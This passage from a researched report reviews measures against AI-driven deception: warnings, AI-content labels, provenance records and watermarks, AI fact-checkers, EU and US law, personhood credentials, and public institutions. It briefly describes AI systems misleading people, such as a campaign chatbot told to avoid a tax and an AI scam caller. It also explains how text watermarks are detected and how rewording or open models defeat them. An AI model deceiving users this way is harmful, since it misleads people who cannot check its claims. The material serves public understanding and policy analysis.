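| Halves belief in false claims only | 70% | 20% | 50 | 72 |

Two of these warnings halve her belief in false claims, but one of them leaves her wrong about most of what she hears. An experiment that measured only belief in false claims would not show the difference. The warning that lowers her belief in both true and false claims by 15 points does not change her discernment, but she makes more mistakes with it. As with honest and fraudulent offers, when most claims are true, general suspicion causes more errors about true claims than it prevents about false ones.

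*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people more suspicious of accurate information too. In *Critical thinking and misinformation vulnerability*, a video made Colombian viewers more sceptical of all news. The researchers defend this result because the true news in their test was as polarising as the fake news. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* points out that part of the extra doubt may come from how researchers design such tests.

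Most people may not need to become more suspicious in general. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combines studies with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. When researchers asked them to judge news items, participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news and were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news.

A lesson might make people more selective than a warning does. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 adults in the United States either watched a video on the history of AI or played the part of a language model in training. The players picked the next word or the better reply and saw their score change. Each participant then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or promoted a particular hotel. The role-playing lesson lowered the chatbot's odds of success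 by 42%, which would reduce a success rate of 50% to 37%. The true effect could be much smaller, since the confidence interval runs from about 4% to 65%.

Among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity on average ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 compared with $61). This is only weak evidence that the lesson helped people tell the two chatbots apart, because few people paid and the charity's chatbot also persuaded fewer of those who had taken the lesson.

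### Labels on text and images

A label marks a text or image as made by AI, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. People can illustrate accurate news with an AI image or put a false caption on a real photograph.

Labelling text as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Most participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded them. Older participants reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

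A label can change how accurate headlines seem without helping people tell true ones from false ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The Debrief describes a smaller experiment with a worse result, in which AI labels made correct science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible.

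Labels on images look more promising when researchers test only misleading images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on such images with 7,579 Americans, and every label reduced belief in the false claims. The label "AI-generated" barely changed people's willingness to share the posts.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also included true posts and real photographs. Its 1,354 participants in the United States and the European Union judged 24 posts each. When a false claim came with an AI image, people judged it correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But labels also made them less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Participants seem to have treated the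 label as a judgement on whether the claim was true. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels than without, scoring 0.41 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 means guessing. The difference was only just statistically significant.

Labelling only some AI images also makes unlabelled images look more trustworthy. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed images to 877 Germans and labelled half of the AI images. The labels made labelled images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations, and made unlabelled images seem more authentic by about a fifth of that amount. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar increase for unlabelled images in two experiments with 11,044 people.

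### Provenance records and watermarks

To label AI-made images automatically, a platform needs a way to recognise them. One way is to read a provenance record, which is information attached to a file about which tool made it, who used the tool and how they edited the result. Under C2PA, a standard that several AI and social media companies have adopted, software creates a short code from the image and its record and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone later alters the image or the record, the code no longer matches. However, the record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot does not include it, and some platforms remove it when a user uploads the file.

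A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID, which OpenAI has also adopted, adds a pattern to images and sound that people cannot notice but a detector can. Meta uses its own watermark. According to the EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, SynthID can fail after heavy compression or editing, and it missed a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. These companies' detectors recognise only their own systems' output, so a negative result does not show that an image is real.

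Software can also watermark text. One common design uses each word to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word next. A detector applies the same rule and counts the green words. In 200 words of text without a watermark, about 100 would be green, with a standard deviation of 7, so a count of 140 almost certainly indicates a watermark. In a text message of 20 words, 14 or more would be green by chance about 6% of the time, so a count of 14 is not conclusive. Rewording the text also weakens the watermark, and a fraudster who runs an open model can leave it out.

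Even when the marks exist, platforms often fail to use them. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted AI images and videos on five large platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. In Indicator's second test, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

At Instagram's rate, labels could do more harm than good. If the German results applied there, the 15 labelled images would lose 0.27 standard deviations of credibility each, or 4.1 in total. The 90 that Instagram missed would gain about 0.054 each, or 4.9 in total. This comparison is rough, because people who rarely see labels may not conclude much when one is missing.

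People who use AI also have a reason not to disclose it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether or not they had to disclose it. An honest campaign that labels its AI-made leaflets would therefore lose trust, while a dishonest one that leaves them unlabelled would not.

Provenance records may be more useful for showing that something is real. YouTube, for example, can display a notice that a video was captured with a camera if the video's record confirms this. A corrupt councillor would find it harder to dismiss a reporter's recording of him as AI-made if it carried such a record. But many genuine recordings don't have one, so its absence would not prove that a recording was fake.

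None of this helps much with the pensioner's two problems. She already knows that the water plant's chatbot is an AI, and a watermark in the fraudulent caller's voice would protect her only if her phone checked for it.

### AI as the checker

An AI system can also check claims for people. In experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, people who believed a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to GPT-4, which answered with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later studies support the result. Boissin and co-authors found in 2025 that such conversations also worked when people thought the AI was human. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a newer model also corrected economic misconceptions.

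The evidence the model gives seems to matter. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports that in follow-up work, the effect on conspiracy beliefs disappeared when the model had to persuade people without counterevidence. But a model that may invent evidence can also talk people into a conspiracy theory, so whether such conversations help depends on who instructs the model.

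Rani and colleagues tested whether people who use an AI checker learn to judge news for themselves. In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with GPT-4o and judged them again, then judged new items alone. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. Their accuracy alone on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

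This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that AI destroys the skill. Everyone used the AI, so there was no comparison group to show what four weeks of such tests would do without it. Boredom could explain some of the decline, although it would probably have lowered accuracy on real news too, and nearly all of the loss came from fake items. Participants were 6.8 points less accurate at the start of the last session, before using the AI in that session, than at the start of the study, but that difference could be chance. The larger drop may therefore be a temporary effect of having just relied on the AI.

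The gain of 21 points is probably larger than people would get in ordinary use. The researchers had removed six of their 55 items because the AI misjudged them. Some participants also came to believe that the AI had taught them to recognise false news, while the group's accuracy without it was falling.

A checker might teach more if it asked questions instead of giving the answer. After conversations in which the AI asked guiding questions, people were better at spotting fakes on their own. The researchers compared many conversational strategies, so this link may be due to chance. Answering questions also takes more of the user's time.

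Losing the skill matters mainly when people have no reliable checker or no time to use one, as when the fraudster on the phone rushes the pensioner.

### Who was tested and who does the work

Like the persuasion experiments, most of these studies used paid online participants. The table shows who took part in four of them and who would have to act if the measure were widely used.

| Measure | Participants | Who does the work |
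|---|---|---|
| Warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Paid online participants in the United States | The company or operator shows it, and the user reads it |
| Lesson (Fan and colleagues) | Paid online participants in the United States who spoke English | The user |
| Image labels (Höltervennhoff and colleagues) | Paid online participants, 3.3% of them aged 65 or over | AI companies, people who post images, and platforms |
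| AI checker (Rani and colleagues) | Paid online participants aged 20 to 63 | The user, who has to decide to ask |

People with little schooling were also rare in the image study, where 1.4% had left school by the tenth grade. In the German experiment, four of the 877 participants were 65 or over. Older Americans reacted worse to AI labels on text, so results from younger people may not apply to them.

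Measures that depend on the user may also miss the people who most need them. Lessons in spotting manipulation reach only those who choose to take them, and people who are short of time or have difficulty reading are less likely to. Warnings and labels require less effort, but the user still has to read and understand them. A better trial would recruit people through libraries, clinics and community groups, offer the warning aloud and in their first language, and test them a few weeks later on both true and false claims.

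## Laws and public institutions

People who cannot check a claim are better protected if someone else has a legal duty to be honest with them or to check for them. The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to mark AI-made content. The United States leaves most such rules to the states, and federal courts have blocked several on election deepfakes.

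### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act contains two bans that bear on deception. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator of that name, they have applied since 2 February 2025. The first ban has four conditions:

1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
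3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was reduced. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

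The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published non-binding guidelines on how to read these conditions. Under these guidelines, a technique can be deceptive even if no human intended it, as when a system learns to deceive in training. An occasional hallucination may fall outside the ban if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is not meant for sensitive subjects such as elections. True statements can probably count as deceptive too, because the Commission draws on consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the buyer's decision.

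The table shows how the first ban would apply to the pensioner's case if she lived in an EU country and the caller were an AI system.

| Condition | Caller posing as her bank | Water plant chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an AI system | Met | Met |
| Deceptive technique | Met, by the false identity | Probably met, by leaving out the property tax |
| Distorted decision | Met, if she sends the money | Probably met, if she would have voted no |
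| Significant harm | Met, by the loss of $30,000 | Doubtful |

The Commission decides whether harm is significant by considering how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The pensioner would lose $3,000 over many years, and only if misled voters caused the measure to pass. A regulator could point to the whole town's loss, which is $6 million if 2,000 households lose $3,000 each. But the Commission also wants the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. It lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and mentions harm to society mostly as something that may accompany them. A badly informed vote is therefore unlikely to count as significant harm, and the ban is much better suited to fraud than to political deception.

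Fraud was already a crime, so the ban adds little against the caller. It matters more for the company that supplied his voice system, which must take reasonable measures against foreseeable misuse.

The pensioner's age brings her under the ban on exploiting vulnerability only if the system makes use of a weakness connected with age, for instance by aiming scams at older people with reduced cognitive capacity. Extreme poverty or migration status can count as a specific social or economic situation, but loneliness does not. Someone who has no time to check, or no local newspaper, has no special protection either. A chatbot that happens to give less educated users worse answers is not automatically exploiting them, but the Commission would take a different view if the company knew its system was unlawfully discriminating and likely to do serious harm, and did nothing.

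### Disclosing chatbots and marking content

Article 50 of the AI Act covers transparency rather than harm. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, giving some companies more time to comply. The changes entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the current dates.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
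|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | The company that supplies the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and some published text on matters of public interest | Whoever uses the system professionally | 2 August 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks to AI output, for systems released from 2 August 2026 | The company that supplies the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Add the same marks, for older systems | The company that supplies the system | 2 December 2026 |

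Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reports that a ban on intimate deepfakes also took effect on 2 December.

In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) wants AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. The second disclosure is the most useful detail for voters, because a campaign's texting agent would have to tell the pensioner that it worked for the campaign. She would still not know that it had instructions to avoid discussing the property tax, but she would have a reason to suspect it.

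The labelling duty has wide exceptions. A private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media does not have to label it. Platforms that only carry other people's content are not covered, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels. Text needs no label if someone has reviewed its substance or has editorial control over it, so a campaign can publish a misleading leaflet written by a model without a label if a knowledgeable employee approves it.

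Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, expects the rules to improve accountability but not to counter the broader threats to European democracies by themselves. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt in August 2026 after Anthropic had explained how it would watermark Claude's text, was more critical. He argued that the Act addresses a threat that never really materialised and places the heaviest burden on people who use AI properly. The experiments on labels partly support his complaint, since labels can also make people doubt true claims.

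Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have required AI services to put a visible label on content that could mislead the public and a hidden one in the file. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell readers when a post is AI-made or suspected to be. Users must declare AI content they upload, and nobody may remove the labels. The duties on platforms fill a gap in Europe's rules. But China also requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which limits what they may say about the state.

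### American law and free speech

American courts treat many lies as protected speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received a military medal, because a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just by being false. Political falsehoods are therefore much harder to regulate than fraud or defamation, which harm particular people.

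More than half of US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, most of which require a label or ban deceptive fakes shortly before a vote. The first major challenge was to California's laws. It came from Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. The label California required would have filled his whole screen. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down the state's ban on deceptive AI election material as a violation of free speech. He also struck down a law that required large platforms to remove or label such material, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

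Montana took a milder approach, requiring a disclaimer on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. In September 2026, a federal judge found that this law, too, probably violated the Constitution (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The ruling stops the state from enforcing the law against a former legislator and a political committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). Voters could see more AI in advertisements in the weeks before the election (Ambarian, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, 2026). Higher courts may disagree with these trial court rulings, but the rulings suggest that even a requirement to label political speech is at risk of being struck down in the United States.

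Rules on disclosing bots are narrow. Since 2019, California has banned the use of a bot that hides that it is a bot in order to deceive someone about the content of a message and so influence a purchase or a vote. A campaign can comply by disclosing that its chatbot is a bot, but this would not help a pensioner who already knows that and cannot check what it says.

A federal law could also override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. A president cannot repeal state laws by order. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Montana's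 election deepfake law was still enforceable until a federal judge limited it on free speech grounds.

The Federal Election Commission, which regulates money in federal campaigns, declined in September 2024 to write new rules on AI. It said an existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for a rival candidate or party applies regardless of the technology used. The ban covers some deepfakes in federal races but does not apply to local ballot measures. In May 2025 the commission lost the quorum it needs to decide cases, and it still lacked one at the end of that year.

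Federal rules on phone calls are stricter. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI voice counts as an "artificial" voice, which callers generally may not use in robocalls without the recipient's consent. The ruling followed calls in New Hampshire in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote in the primary. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and he told the Associated Press that he would not pay the fine. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, was easier to penalize. It settled for $1 million and agreed to check callers' identities more strictly, which may also stop other callers.

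### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A label depends on the honesty of whoever runs the AI system. Steven Adler and co-authors propose a different approach to fake accounts in *Personhood credentials* (2024). Real people would carry a digital credential that proves they are human without revealing who they are. One way to do this works as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received one of its credentials.
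2. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer approves it without seeing it.
3. When she joins a website, her phone proves that it holds an approved number without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The phone also combines the secret number with the website's name to produce a code. She gets the same code every time she visits that site, so she cannot open a second account there. Other sites get different codes, so they cannot combine their records of her.

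Under this system, the operator who invented a young father and a retired plumber to praise the water plant would need two people's credentials. An operator could still build a swarm, because people could sell or lend their credentials, but it would cost more. If credentials sold for $20 each, 1,000 personas would cost $20,000, which is a lot to spend on a town's ballot measure but little for a government. A credential also cannot show that its owner wrote the posts or that they are true.

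Privacy is the main objection to these credentials. The mathematics can hide a user's identity from websites, but the issuer still has to check who she is, and may collect sensitive data to do so. World, a company that scans people's irises to issue a similar credential, had to stop collecting data in Spain in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' data in 2025. The credentials could also exclude people without identity papers or a smartphone from commenting or signing petitions online, and many of these people already have limited ability to check what they are told. A single issuer could also silence a critic by refusing or cancelling her credential.

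Adler and co-authors recommend having several issuers so that none becomes too powerful. This helps, but it weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a website accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could open up to five accounts there. A site could reasonably tolerate that, since five accounts are far fewer than the thousands a swarm can run.

### Institutions that check for everyone

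A town has a strong reason to pay someone to check the county's tax tables once, even though a voter with 90 cents at stake has little reason to spend an hour on them herself. When a wrong decision would cost the town's households $6 million, a $2,000 independent analysis is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than one in 3,000. If 2,000 households each checked the tables separately, they would spend 2,000 hours.

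In California, a county or city attorney already usually writes an impartial analysis of a local measure, which voters receive before the election. Oregon has gone further with its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of about 20 randomly chosen voters studies a state measure for several days, questions both sides and writes a page for the official voters' pamphlet. Either document would give the pensioner a short text to compare with the chatbot's answer. But the town attorney works for the council that wants the plant, so a panel of residents might be more credible.

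Consumer agencies can test claims that customers have no means of checking. Workado advertised that its software recognised AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the software was only 53% accurate on ordinary text in independent tests, and in 2025 it ordered Workado to stop making claims the company could not support. Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations, and closed the case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. Both authorities used ordinary consumer law rather than special rules on AI.

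Fact-checkers do similar work for public claims. Meta, which had been an important supporter, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and now relies on notes written by users. Neither method covers private conversations with a chatbot.

Banks can protect people after a deception has succeeded. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who were tricked into sending money to a fraudster within the country, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made them easier to deceive. American law usually makes a bank refund a transfer that the customer did not authorise, but not one that a caller persuaded her to make. The pensioner would probably get her $30,000 back in Britain and nothing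 in the United States. EU legislators agreed in November 2025 on a narrower duty to refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their own bank.

A refund duty also gives banks a reason to check payments. If the pensioner's bank had to pay $15,000, half of her loss, a $20 phone call to her before it released an unusual payment would be worthwhile if more than one in 750 such payments were fraudulent and the call stopped the fraud. British banks may also hold a suspicious payment for up to three extra days, which defeats a caller who depends on haste. The usual objection, that people become careless if they expect a refund, seems weak when the victim faces a frightening call and cannot be sure of being repaid. A stronger objection is that banks will delay more honest payments and pass the cost on to all their customers.

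*The Evolution of Deception* (Ştefan Sarkadi and co-authors, 2021) tested what kind of policing works best in simulated societies where people could share knowledge honestly, withhold it or deceive others. Knowledge was a public good, which everyone could use whether or not they contributed to it, and successful strategies spread over time. Honest sharing recovered when institutions investigated both withholding and deception case by case, in a decentralised way.

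An example with invented numbers shows why policing has to cover both openly withholding knowledge and pretending to contribute it. Five people can each contribute knowledge at a cost of 1. The contributions triple in value, and everyone gets an equal share. If all five contribute, each gains 2 (15/5 − 1). Someone who withholds while the others contribute gains 2.4 (12/5). A fine of 1 for openly withholding reduces this to 1.4, but someone who pretends to contribute, at a cost of 0.2, avoids the fine and gains 2.2. If investigators also catch half of the pretenders and fine them 1, pretending brings in only 1.7 on average, and contributing honestly becomes the best choice.

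This simulation result supports having many separate investigators, such as election offices, consumer agencies and banks, instead of a single national body that decides what is true. But simulated people follow simple rules, and a simulation cannot show whether real investigators would stay honest.

### Censorship, chilled speech and offenders abroad

Opponents of these laws fear censorship most. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its "verified" badge without a real identity check. Later that month, the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners against disinformation and online hate from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. The fine is a weak example of censorship, since it did not require X to remove any opinion.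 But the worry is reasonable, because China limits what chatbots may say about the state.

A law can also discourage speech that it allows. The EU's rules on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, require labels on advertisements and restrict how campaigns target voters. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. Their withdrawal probably removed some deceptive messages, but made it harder for new parties and small campaigns to reach voters.

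Narrow laws are the best reply to both objections. A ban on impersonating a bank, or on giving a false date for an election, doesn't restrict any political opinion. The Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. Such a law would cover a chatbot deliberately set up to give voters the wrong polling day, but not one that says the water plant creates no new income tax. A law broad enough to forbid that answer would also threaten many ordinary campaign leaflets.

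People who deceive from abroad are difficult to punish under any law. Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers foreign users of AI who foresee that their deepfakes will circulate in the EU, but a propagandist in Moscow will not pay a European fine, and neither will the criminal groups in Southeast Asia that run investment scams. Governments have more power over the domestic companies these people depend on, including phone networks, banks and platforms. Regulating those companies works well against fraud, because the money has to pass through a bank that can hold it. It works less well against false political claims, which can spread without a bank's involvement, and misled voters cannot change their votes after the polls close.
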